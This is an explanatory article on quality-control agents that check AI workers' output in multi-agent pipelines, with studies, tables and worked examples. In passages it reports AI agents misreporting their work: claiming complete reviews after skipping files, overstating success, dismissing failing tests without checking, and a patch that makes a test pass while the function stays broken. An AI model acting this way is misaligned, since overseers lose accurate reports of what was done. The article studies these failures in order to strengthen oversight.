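# Quality-control agents in multi-agent AI pipelines: what they check, what the worker has already checked, and what both miss

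## What a quality-control agent is and where it sits in a pipeline

A quality-control agent, or QC agent, is an AI agent that inspects another AI agent's output and either accepts it or sends it back, roughly as a code reviewer does with a programmer's work. Research papers also call it a verifier, a reviewer, an evaluator or a judge. How much its approval is worth depends on which documents it reads, what it can do with them, and how much of its checking the other agent has already done.

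A large language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when software lets it search the web, edit files or run code, read the results and choose its next action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's plan as the sequence of actions it commits to carrying out. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses the term "agentic AI" for systems of coordinated agents that break tasks down, delegate the parts and keep working over long periods with little supervision. A multi-agent pipeline is a simple system of this type, in which the agents work in a set order and each passes its output to the next.

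### From request to release

A typical pipeline has a planner that turns the user's request into steps and instructions, a worker that carries them out, and a QC agent that checks the results. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this division of labour with a school arithmetic problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The planner splits the problem into four subtasks (pick out the numbers, subtract the breakfast eggs, subtract the baking eggs, multiply by the price) and assigns each to a specialised worker. A separate verifier then marks each worker's output PASS or FAIL. The first subtraction comes out as 5 instead of 13, the later workers return blanks, and the task fails. Because each step has its own verdict, a person can trace the failure back to the first subtraction.

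Larger jobs put more documents between the user and the result:

request → requirements → plan → brief → output and evidence → verdict → release or rework

The request may be a single sentence. The requirements are the full written statement of what the user needs, including constraints and exceptions. The planner uses them to write the plan and then the brief, which is the shortened set of instructions that the worker receives. The worker hands over an output, for example a program or a report, usually with evidence such as command logs, test results or a list of sources. The QC agent examines some or all of this material and issues a verdict, and the pipeline then releases the output or returns it to the worker.

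In many pipelines only the wording of the prompts keeps these roles apart. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, a set of test tasks for agent teams, enforce the separation with operating-system permissions instead:

| Permission | Planner | Worker | QC agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full requirements | yes | no | yes |
| Read the brief | yes | yes | no |
| Read the worker's files and logs | no | yes | yes |
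| Change files and run commands | no | yes | no |
| Write the verdict | no | no | yes |

This QC agent can notice that the output falls short of the requirements. But without the brief, it can only guess from the messages between the roles whether the worker ignored an instruction or the planner never passed it on.

In TeamBench the requirements exist before the planner starts, but in some other pipelines the planner writes them. In a coding pipeline that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in March 2026, the user types one to four sentences and the planner expands them into a product specification. A one-sentence request for a retro game maker became 16 features spread over ten "sprints", or blocks of work. Some features, such as an AI-assisted level designer, came from the planner's standing instructions and not from the user. Before each sprint, the worker and the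 QC agent agreed on a written contract stating what would count as done. The contract for the level editor had 27 criteria. The QC agent therefore checks the work against documents that other agents wrote or that it helped write, while the user wrote only the original request.

### What the QC agent reads, does and returns

A QC agent needs at least the worker's output and a standard to compare it with, such as the requirements, the brief, or a rubric (a list of criteria with a description of what satisfies each one). Many designs also provide context independence, which means withholding the worker's conversation and reasoning so that the QC agent doesn't start from the worker's account of why the output is right. Model independence means that the QC agent runs on a different underlying model from the worker. A pipeline can have either kind of independence without the other.

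A QC agent is also limited by its tools. TeamBench's QC agent can only read, so it learns what happened during the work from the files and the worker's logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes how a reviewer can see that the tests pass and the list of changed lines is short, yet the record may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered. A QC agent that can run commands can repeat the worker's tests to see whether the result holds, and can write tests that the worker never tried. In Anthropic's coding pipeline, the QC agent uses a web browser to click through the running application as a user would, which reveals faults that are hard to see in the code.

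Verdicts are often a plain pass or fail, as in TeamBench. Anthropic's coding pipeline scores each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the threshold, the sprint fails and the worker gets detailed feedback. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a commercial version of the same idea, lists five possible results. "Satisfied" ends the loop, and "needs revision" starts another round. "Failed" means that the rubric does not fit the deliverable, for instance because it contradicts the task description, so the fault may lie in the instructions rather than the work. "Interrupted" means that someone stopped the run. "Max iterations reached" means that the loop ended after a set number of rounds (three by default, 20 at most) with the output still unapproved, so somebody has to decide what to do with it.

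A QC agent can judge questions that are hard to program into a test script, such as whether a quoted passage supports the claim beside it, but its judgement may be mistaken. A test script runs only the checks its programmer wrote, but it always gives the same answer for the same input. Researchers therefore often use a script to score the QC agent. TeamBench has one for every task, separate from the QC agent's verdict, and counts a submission as right only if it passes every check. A hidden test or human judgement used as the ground truth in this way is called a grader.

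A QC agent also differs from a worker that checks its own output. Most workers do run self-checks, and Anthropic's coding pipeline instructs the worker to evaluate each sprint before handing it over. But Anthropic reports that agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person would find it plainly mediocre. A separate QC agent is still a language model and is somewhat lenient towards machine-written work, but Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a worker critical of its own work.

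### A writer and its checker

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's agent platform, gives an example in which a worker writes a one-page report on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States, and a QC agent checks it. The worker's instructions list seven topics and allow at most six sources, each with a short word-for-word quotation. The platform calls its QC agent a "grader", though it is not a grader in the sense above. The QC agent starts with an empty context and receives the rubric and the same tools as the worker. It also runs on the same model, so the design has context independence but not model independence.

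The rubric is stricter than the worker's task description. The task description lists "named-operator economics", but the rubric requires a specific charging company's net profit or loss, cited to the company's own annual or quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The QC agent must also open every cited web page, search it for the quoted words and decide whether the passage supports the claim.

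The QC agent rejected the first draft on two of the seven topics. The section on demand charges, the fees utilities charge for peak power use, had no figure in it, and the source for the charging company EVgo's financial loss was a news article. All six quotations were accurate. The worker added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and found a document on the regulator's website, but it was a press release that EVgo had filed there, and the QC agent rejected the report again. In the third round, the worker cited the annual report and the QC agent accepted the report. The run took about 13 minutes.

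Nowicki and Bhat also consider giving the rubric to the worker and dropping the second agent. They think this helps the worker know what to aim for, but that the worker "is still grading its own work" and will not reopen a page it has already cited or notice that a quotation it remembers differs slightly from the page. They attribute much of the QC agent's usefulness to the rubric's wording. If a criterion only requires that the report "covers" demand charges, the QC agent can skim the text, find a paragraph on the subject and approve it without opening a source.

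### Five levels of check

The two rejections turned on different questions from the ones the QC agent answered when it matched quotations. A QC agent can check work at five levels, and the charging report illustrates each of them:

| Level | Question | In the charging report |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Is the output complete and well formed? | Each source entry has a quotation, a title and an address |
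| Execution | Did the steps run, and did they give this result? | The cited page opens and contains the quoted words |
| Conformance to the brief | Does the output follow the worker's instructions? | The report covers the seven listed topics |
| Conformance to the requirements | Does the output meet the full statement of need? | EVgo's loss comes from its annual or quarterly report |
| Fitness of the plan | Would the plan, carried out perfectly, serve the user's purpose? | The seven topics are the ones the reader needs |

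Work that passes at one level can still fail at the next. The second draft had accurate quotations and a source on the regulator's own site, which appeared to satisfy the worker's instructions, but it failed the stricter standard that only the QC agent had. *The Monday Morning Agent* (Ismay and Smith, 2026) pairs an analyst agent with a checker on a claim about football, and the checker catches errors that change the meaning of a result even though the counts behind it are correct. Rubrics often mix the levels. Anthropic's sample rubric for a company valuation requires that all figures be in one spreadsheet file, which is a matter of form, and that growth assumptions be reasonable, which takes knowledge of the business to judge. If the QC agent reports only "all criteria met", a reader can't tell how much of the approval rests on the easy items.

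Nobody in the charging example checked the fifth level. The rubric takes the seven topics as given, but a reader deciding where to build a station might have needed something else, such as local traffic. The same gap would appear in the duck problem if the planner forgot the baking eggs. The workers would subtract 3 from 16, multiply 13 by $2 and report $26 instead of the correct $18, without making a mistake in any step. This is a plan flaw, meaning that the plan or brief would not meet the requirements even if the workers followed it exactly. The wrong subtraction in the original example was an execution error, meaning that the worker did not do what the plan or brief laid down. The verifier that Sung and colleagues built checks each worker against its assigned subtask, so it is suited to finding execution errors. People did the fifth-level check, removing invalid plans by hand before the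 workers started.

### Verification and validation

Engineers made a similar distinction long before language models. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 version, in which validation means asking "am I building the right product?" and verification means asking "am I building the product right?" NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product complies with each of its requirements, and validation as showing that the product achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment and meets its customers' expectations.

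Verification and validation can use the same methods, which NASA lists as test, analysis, inspection and demonstration, but they use different references. Verification checks the product against the approved requirements, while validation checks it against a description of how people will use it. On this reading, the first four levels of check are verification and the fifth is validation. Anthropic's browser-driving QC agent shows why the reference matters more than the method. It behaves like a user, as a validation test would, but it mostly compares what it finds with the sprint contract. If the contract describes the wrong feature, even careful testing against it will only confirm that the worker built that feature.

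Validation can begin before a product is finished. NASA recommends frequent validation during the early design phases, when changing direction is still feasible, and Dantas and colleagues likewise allow for checks on an agent's plan before, during or after its execution. A QC agent that receives only finished work can catch a flaw in the plan only when fixing it takes the most work.

### False accepts and false rejects

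Every verdict can be wrong in one of two ways:

| | The work is right | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| QC agent accepts | correct accept | false accept |
| QC agent rejects | false reject | correct reject |

The false-accept rate is the share of wrong work that the QC agent approves, and the false-reject rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since an agent that approves everything has a false-reject rate of zero. Kim and colleagues found that QC agents often approve wrong work.

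The false-accept rate is also easy to confuse with the share of released work that is wrong. Suppose a worker produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the QC agent approves 8 of the wrong ones and rejects 4 of the right ones. Its false-accept rate is 8 in 20, or 40%, and its false-reject rate is 4 in 80, or 5%. The pipeline releases 84 outputs, of which 8, just under 10%, are wrong. If the worker made only 5 errors in 100 and the QC agent's two rates stayed the same, the pipeline would release about 92 outputs, and only about 2% of them would be wrong, even though the checking had not improved.

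A QC agent can make a false accept even when its judgement is sound. Jarmak separates whether a check ran reliably and on the intended version of the work from whether its judgement can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. A QC agent with good tests still fails the first requirement if it runs them on yesterday's copy of a program.

The two errors also have different consequences. Nowicki and Bhat point out that an overly strict QC agent causes an extra round of revision, while an overly lenient one ends the loop with the bad version still in place.

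## Which checks the worker and the QC agent both perform

The worker has nearly always checked its work before a QC agent sees it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. After reaching a complete solution, the agents ran some check on it in 99.53% of cases. How much a QC agent adds depends on how much it repeats those checks.

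### Who checks each level

The two roles usually divide the five levels of check like this:

| Level | Worker | QC agent |
|---|---|---|
| Form | usually | usually, often with a script |
| Execution | almost always | yes, if it can run commands |
| Conformance to the brief | yes | only if it receives the brief |
| Conformance to the requirements | only if it receives them in full | yes, this is its main job |
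| Fitness of the plan | rarely | rarely |

The worker and the QC agent overlap most on checks of form and execution. Both tend to catch crashes, because any agent that runs a program learns whether it starts. Wrong results that look normal are harder to catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately broke agents' tools. The agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an obvious error message, but in only 59% when it returned a believable wrong value. If the QC agent runs the same command as the worker and reads the same plausible number, its check adds little.

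At the next two levels, the overlap depends on which documents each agent reads. In TeamBench, the worker never sees the full requirements, so only the QC agent can check the work against them. In many coding pipelines, both agents read a single specification that serves as both the brief and the requirements, so the overlap extends to the fourth level.

But workers understand some parts of a task better than others. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted the factual claims from four models' written reasoning on 100 programming tasks and checked them against the evidence. At least 5.5% of the claims about what the task required were wrong, compared with 13.5% of the claims about how the existing code behaved. The researchers traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches (proposed code changes) to wrong claims of some kind. A QC agent that only compares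 the output with the requirements is therefore rechecking what workers understand best, and it may also need to read the code that the worker built on.

Neither the worker nor the QC agent normally checks whether the plan is right. Anthropic's sprint contracts are a partial exception, because the QC agent reviews what the worker proposes to build before any code exists, but both agents still start from the planner's specification. Reviewing a plan also doesn't replace checking the result. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reviewed its own plan and correctly listed everything the task required, then accepted its own unsupported claim that it had finished.

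### Useful and wasted repetition

Repeating a check is useful when the second result could differ from the first, for example because the worker reported the first inaccurately. The pipeline that produced *GameLogicBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks about video-game rules, used a review agent to inspect each new task. The agent was instructed to rerun the tests to obtain every figure, and not to trust any from the agents that built the task, because reported and measured figures had disagreed "more than once in this project".

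A QC agent may also test a case that the worker didn't. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a search pattern to find dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. A worker without a QC agent wrote a pattern that assumed the address came before the date. The pattern passed all 39 of the worker's final tests but failed the grader. In another run, a QC agent tried a line with the date first, and the pattern missed the date. The worker corrected the pattern and passed. In a second task, a worker rewrote an old COBOL program in Python and tested it on valid and invalid transactions. The QC agent tried a transaction that took an account below zero, and the new program wrote a minus sign that didn't fit the original record format.

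Rerunning the same test on the same code rarely helps. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django wraps an output stream in its own object. Calling "flush" on that object should send any waiting text immediately, but it had no effect. The project's official test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether the underlying stream was flushed at any point. One model changed the code so that every write triggered a flush, but left the flush command broken. The writes made the test pass, and a QC agent rerunning it would get the same result. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the first write and then called flush, the patch failed. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept writing but have no flush function, which had worked before the change.

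Workers often repeat their own checks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 runs and found that agents repeated identical tests without changing their code in between on 49.67% to 83.00% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. These repeats accounted for up to 5.39% of a task's cost. In one run, the agent ran the same test eight times and got the same missing-module error each time. Handovers between agents also caused repetition. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about half of the redundant reading came from the main agent rereading code that a helper agent had already read, because the helper had returned only a summary. A QC agent that receives only a summary would probably have to reread the code too.

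Asking the worker to look again is not necessarily cheaper than bringing in a second agent. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches with seven coding models on two sets of programming tasks. In one approach, the worker tried to finish and received an automatic message that its work was incomplete, whether or not that was true. In the other, a separate QC agent running on a cheaper model examined the work and reported what it found:

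| Approach | Extra tasks solved, Terminal-Bench | Cost | Extra tasks solved, SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker told to keep going | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 1.60 to 1.76 times | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.56 times |
| Separate QC agent | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 1.13 to 1.25 times | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.04 times |

On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, the two approaches raised accuracy by similar amounts, so the QC agent's main advantage was its lower cost. The QC agent's value also depends on how capable the worker is. When Anthropic moved its coding pipeline to a more capable model, it replaced the check after every sprint with a single check at the end. Anthropic found that the QC agent was unnecessary overhead on tasks the new model handled reliably alone, but still helped on the harder parts.

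### Checks that nobody performs

When the checks are divided, each agent can also leave a check to the other. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) call this "responsibility diffusion / verification vacuum" and list it among the risks of delegation in company workflows, where somebody must still own each duty after the work changes hands. In a worker and QC pipeline, the worker may skip an awkward case because a reviewer will look at the output, while the reviewer sees passing tests and assumes that they covered it.

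*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of a missed check. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to a new branch in the main project, while the request it was meant to update followed a branch in a contributor's own copy. Rerunning the tests would not have revealed the mistake. Somebody had to open the request and see whether it had changed. Overstated success of this general kind made up 235 of the unfaithful claims in that study, or 69.3%.

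Defects can remain after several rounds of review. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote their own version of `less`, a standard program for reading text files. Eleven of its command-line options still did nothing after four rounds of auditing and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. A test can confirm that a program accepts an option without checking that the option does anything.

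A reviewer may also skip part of its own job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a finding that coding agents skipped files they were told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the skipped files. The paper recommends that every verification claim state what the agent checked and where. Zhang and colleagues apply this by instructing their QC agent to list every requirement with the test it ran and the output it saw, and to write "unverified" where it could not run the decisive test.

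### Why a worker's passing tests are weak evidence

A passing test is informative if the test would probably have failed on wrong work. Luo and colleagues measured how often workers' own checks meet that standard. They recreated the state of the computer when each agent first had a complete solution, ran the official grader on it, and compared the grader's result with the results of the agent's own checks.

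The self-checks caught 61.43% of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. These rates imply that most first solutions were wrong, which is why nearly half of those that passed were wrong even though the checks caught most errors. A failed self-check is therefore much stronger evidence that a solution is wrong than a passed one is that it is correct. Self-checking was still worthwhile, since the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points from the first complete version to the final one.

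Writing more tests doesn't solve the problem. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with models from late 2025. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers changed the instructions to encourage or discourage test files, the number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 in 500, which was not statistically significant. The files had more statements that print a value than statements that check one, which may partly explain the result, since a script that only prints values cannot fail when one is wrong.

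*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a passing self-test can mean little on longer work. The benchmark tested ten coding agents on 73 tasks. In each task, the agent builds a software feature and extends it over several stages, receiving one specification at a time. Hidden tests score every stage, but the agent never learns the result, and no person or QC agent steps in.

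The agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing self-test. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing self-test and 50.4% of all stages. The self-test result was therefore a weak predictor of the hidden-test result.

Results were worst when the previous stage had failed. Only 24.5% of those stages with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests. The agents were building on broken code, and in 94.9% of these stages they never noticed the earlier error. Their new tests rarely covered old behaviour. They also tended to explain away failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent declared the failure unrelated to its own changes or older than them. It had run the same test on the starting code to check in only 23 of those 321.

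Testing every acceptance criterion helped only somewhat. When the self-tests did so, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some criteria. A test can target the right behaviour and still expect the wrong result. The researchers examined 60 stages in which self-tests covering every criterion passed but the hidden tests failed, excluding stages that followed a failure. In 34 of them, the specifications explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet. That expectation followed from the specifications in 12 more and from the existing code in the other 14. A QC agent with the same specifications and code would have had what it needed to find these errors.

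In 236 of the 1,304 failed stages in FeatureArc, the hidden tests could not compile against the agent's code. The agent was responsible in 228 of these, most often because a function was missing or had the wrong type. The current specification contained 44.1% of the missing names. A script that compared the names in the specification with those in the code could have caught many of these failures, so this is one of the easiest checks to give a QC agent.

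Trying the product on real work can reveal more than adding tests. The study that re-created `less` also had agents write a version of `make`, a tool that assembles programs from their source files. It passed every test the agents wrote, but at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers then used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. This exposed missing features, which took about another week to fix. The agents had derived the tests and the code from the same specification, so the tests could not reveal needs that both had missed.

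### Measuring the overlap: "Who Verifies the Builder?"

These studies mostly concern workers whose code was wrong, but a worker's tests can also be weak evidence when its code is right. A worker may implement ten behaviours correctly but test only seven. No test then shows that the other three work, and a later change could break them without any test failing. Sion and April (2026) measured this gap in October 2026 in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a preregistered study whose main hypotheses and analysis they fixed before running it.

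They used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. One stored documents and handled payments, one booked rooms, and one managed equipment loans. Sion and April wrote the first, and two models not otherwise used in the study wrote the others. Each service came with a correct reference version, a few tests that the worker could see, and a larger hidden set. Each also had seeded faults, which are small errors deliberately added to the reference version one at a time. All 46 faults passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. There were 14 in documents and payments, 17 in room booking, and 15 in equipment loans.

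The worker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the specification and the visible tests, wrote the program and its own tests, and revised both for up to five rounds. A QC agent with a fresh context then wrote further tests under one of four conditions. In condition A, it worked from the specification without seeing the code. In B, it read the specification and the code together. In AB, it first wrote tests from the specification, which the researchers froze, and then read the code and added more. AB′ followed the same steps with GPT-5.5, a model from another provider. The baseline, SV (self-validation), used only the worker's tests. Whenever a QC agent's test failed on the worker's program, the worker received a description of the failure, but not the test itself, and could either fix the program or dispute the finding. Each service went through the process five times, giving 15 runs per condition:

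| Condition | Seeded faults found | Extra tokens per run | Correct programs blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV: worker's own tests | 85.1% | none | 0 |
| A: specification only | 90.6% | 67,400 | 13 |
| B: specification and code | 93.7% | 76,400 | 11 |
| AB: specification, then code | 95.4% | 125,900 | 14 |
| AB′: AB with another provider's model | 85.1% | 69,800 | 4 |

(Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.)

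For the main comparison, Sion and April compared how often each set of tests found each fault over the five runs. The QC agent's tests in condition AB found 11 faults more often than the worker's tests did, the worker's tests found one fault more often, and the two tied on 34. This split is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses).

The ties measure how far the two agents' checks overlapped. The detection rates for each service imply that both sets of tests caught 33 of the 34 tied faults in every run and missed the other one, in the loans service, every time. So for 33 of the 46 faults, or 72%, the QC agent's tests found only what the worker's tests had already found. The QC agent's advantage came from 11 of the 46 faults, seven in room booking and four in documents and payments. The two agents' detection rates were the same for the loans service.

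The worker's tests missed two subtle faults. The first involved the idempotency key, a label on a payment request that prevents a retry from charging the customer twice. The specification tied this key to the user. The worker implemented this correctly but never tested it, so a faulty version that tied the key to the login session passed all of the worker's tests. The same happened with the bookmark that lets a user fetch the next page of a list. Over five runs, there were ten chances to catch these faults. The worker's tests caught none, and the QC agent's tests caught six.

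#### Specification first, or code first

In condition AB, the agent wrote one set of tests from the specification alone and a second set after opening the code. Counting each fault once per run, both sets caught the same 186 faults, only the first caught another 27, and only the second caught another 7. Sion and April conclude that the specification-first phase does most of the detecting. That conclusion needs some care, because a QC agent that started with the code (condition B) found slightly more faults than one that never saw it (condition A). In AB, the agent already had its first set of tests when it opened the code, so it had less reason to test the same behaviour again.

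The clearer benefit of starting from the specification was exposing ambiguities. The QC agent raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs of this phase. In the documents service, Sion and April had deliberately left five points undecided. One was whether case-insensitivity should extend to letters outside the basic English alphabet. The QC agent asked about this in four of five runs in condition A and three of five in AB. In three of five runs in A and all five in AB, it asked whether an empty idempotency key was valid. The worker never raised either question, and neither did the QC agent in condition B or AB′. Both questions are about the requirements, so passing more tests cannot answer them.

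#### The other provider's model

The second preregistered comparison tested model independence by comparing a QC agent on the worker's model with one on GPT-5.5. The same-model agent did better on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 did better on none, and they tied on 33. Overall, GPT-5.5 found the same share of faults as the worker's own tests. Because the study compared only one pair of models, it cannot separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in skill at this job.

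#### Blocked programs and a broken harness

The QC agent's tests also rejected a lot of good work. The worker's final program passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs, so any rejection was a mistake. If the pipeline had blocked release whenever a QC agent's test failed, it would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs under condition AB.

Most of these blocks came from a bug in the experiment's harness, the software that ran the tests. The harness called every test without arguments, so some of the QC agent's tests, which used a common format that runs one test on a list of inputs, crashed on every program, including the reference version. These made up 282 of the 323 tests counted as invalid. In one run the worker correctly diagnosed the problem from the error messages and left its program unchanged. When Sion and April ran the tests properly, the number of blocked programs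 fell to 8 in AB, 6 each in A and B, and none in AB′. The main result became slightly stronger, with 11 faults favouring the QC agent and none favouring the worker.

Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the QC agents' tests required the wrong behaviour. But if a program must pass every test to be released, one bad test can block it, so even a low rate has a large effect.

A harness can also err in the other direction, by recording a successful review when there has not been one. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that sends finished code to a model from another provider for review. Its developers found three ways this could happen in their own software, one of which they discovered only after they had started collecting data.

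#### What a correct worker leaves untested

The worker produced no faulty program in these 15 runs, so a QC agent would have prevented no bad releases. The seeded faults show only which set of tests would better protect a program against a future mistake. The high overlap may depend on the setting, which combined a strong worker with small services and precise specifications. FeatureArc's agents worked on larger codebases over several stages, and roughly half of their stages failed. A QC agent would have had many more errors to find there, though FeatureArc did not test one.

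### Rules for dividing the roles

Sion and April propose five rules for separating the worker from the QC agent, and their results support some better than others.

The first rule, no self-certification, is that the worker's tests never count as release evidence on their own. Under a similar rule in Jarmak, a worker's report can mark an attempt as ready for verification, but only independently observed evidence can mark the work as complete. The missed faults support this rule, since the worker's tests did not cover behaviour that mattered. But a pipeline that followed the rule and blocked release whenever a test failed would have held back most of the 15 correct programs that a pipeline without the rule would have released. The case for the rule is stronger where workers fail more often, as in FeatureArc.

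Under the rule "verify, do not repair", the QC agent demonstrates a defect and leaves the fix to the worker. Sion and April argue that a QC agent that repairs becomes a second worker with the same incentives as the first. They did not test this, because no condition let the QC agent edit the program. The harness fault gives the rule some indirect support. The QC agents sent back many invalid complaints, but no program became incorrect as a result because the worker could dispute them. A QC agent that could edit might have changed correct code to satisfy a broken test. Zhang and colleagues also forbid their QC agent to modify the work, arguing that this destroys the thing it is judging. A later section covers what happened when QC agents did edit.

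A third rule withholds the QC agent's tests from the worker, so that the worker can't write code just to pass them. In the experiment, the worker had no reason to try this, because its programs were already correct before the QC agent checked them. The worker's diagnosis of the harness fault suggests that a description of a failure can be enough for it to act on.

The results give more direct evidence about writing tests from the specification before reading the code. Condition B skipped that step and found nearly as many faults as AB with about 60% of the tokens, but it did not raise either of the two ambiguities that A and AB raised. Whether the step is worth the extra tokens depends on how much a team trusts its specification.

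The last rule is to report what remains unverified and leave the release decision to a person. The false blocks are a good reason to show that person the individual tests, including the ones the worker disputes, because a "block" verdict alone would have been wrong almost every time. The study did not produce such reports or test them with people. A list of unverified items can also include only what some agent thought to ask. No agent in any condition asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which was Sion and April's own example of an open question.

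## How a correct check of the work can pass a flawed plan

A QC agent compares the worker's output with a reference, and the comparison can only reveal differences between the two. If the reference is the brief, the argument runs as follows:

1. The QC agent establishes that the output conforms to the brief.
2. The output is right for the user if it conforms to the brief and if the brief itself would meet the requirements.
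3. The QC agent has not examined whether the brief would meet the requirements, so it has not established that the output is right for the user.

A QC agent can therefore do its job without a mistake and still approve work that the user can't use.

Some developers build pipelines this way deliberately. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that writes both the instructions for each subtask and the tests that the result must pass. The workers never see the user's task, and the verifier applies the tests without considering the task as a whole. The pipeline solved 41.2% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, compared with 21.4% for a multi-agent pipeline without a verifier. But it draws up a new plan only after a subtask has repeatedly failed its tests. If the planner misreads the task and writes tests that fit the misreading,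 every subtask can pass and nothing triggers a new plan.

Sion and April describe the same problem within a single worker. A worker that misreads its specification can write code and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. A flawed brief produces the same false agreement between two agents, the worker and the quality-control agent.

### A worked example: 200 lost customers

In an invented example, a firm starts the quarter with 2,000 customers. During the quarter, 120 cancel and another 80 let a fixed-term contract run out without renewing. At the end of the quarter, a manager asks, "How many customers did we lose last quarter?" The correct answer is 200, or 10%.

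The planner overlooks the lapsed contracts and writes a brief instructing the worker to count the customers with a cancellation date in the quarter and give the result as a share of 2,000. The worker writes a database query, runs it and reports 120 customers, or 6%. The QC agent receives the brief, the query, the log and the answer. It reruns the query, gets 120 again, checks the division and approves the answer.

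Neither agent made an execution error. The five levels of check give these results:

| Level | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The answer has a whole number and a percentage | pass |
| Execution | The query runs and returns 120, and 120 ÷ 2,000 is 6% | pass |
| Conformance to the brief | The query counts cancellations dated within the quarter | pass |
| Conformance to the requirements | A written definition of a lost customer includes lapsed contracts | fail, but only if the QC agent has the definition |
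| Fitness of the plan | Customers can leave without cancelling | fail, but only if the QC agent knows this |

The QC agent could also look for duplicate records or test the first and last days of the quarter. Those tests would make it more confident that 120 customers cancelled, but they would not bring the answer closer to 200.

Other inputs could expose the flaw. The manager's question uses the word "lose", which is broader than "cancel", so a careful QC agent might check whether the difference matters. The firm's definition of a lost customer would settle that question, and the contract records would show 80 contracts that ended without a renewal.

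A count of customers at the end of the quarter would help even a QC agent that had never considered lapsed contracts. Suppose the firm started the quarter with 2,000 customers and gained 50. If only the 120 customers that the query found had left, the firm would have 1,930, but it has 1,850. The other 80 must have left in some way that the query did not cover.

### What the brief and the output cannot reveal

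Suppose a different manager at the same firm asks, "How many customers cancelled last quarter?" The planner writes the same brief, the worker runs the same query, and the answer is again 120, which is correct this time.

A QC agent given only the brief, the output and the logs sees the same material in both cases, so it has to treat them alike. An approval is a false accept for the manager who asked about losses, and a rejection is a false reject for the manager who asked about cancellations.

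Randomness in the QC agent's verdicts doesn't help. A language model may give different verdicts on the same input, so let *p* be the probability that it approves this material. It errs with probability *p* when the manager asked about losses and 1 − *p* when the manager asked about cancellations. These add up to 1, so on this pair of requests the QC agent does no better than a coin toss.

A QC agent can do better on average if one request is more common. If nine in ten managers whose questions lead to this brief want only cancellations, an agent that always approves will be wrong one time in ten, but all of its errors will fall on the managers who wanted something else. A stronger model may be better at guessing which request is more common, but it still can't tell the two cases apart.

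To tell "lost" from "cancelled", the QC agent needs the original request or a statement of requirements that preserves the difference. The planner's summary may not be enough, because a planner that has confused the two is likely to repeat the mistake there.

### Why the original request is not enough

The same limit can apply even when the QC agent has the request. Managers at two firms might both ask how many customers they lost. One firm sells monthly subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels, and the other sells fixed-term contracts that customers can let expire. Both planners write the cancellation brief, and both workers report 120. That answer is right only at the subscription firm, but the request, brief, output and logs are the same at both. To tell the two cases apart, the QC agent would also need to know how customers leave each firm.

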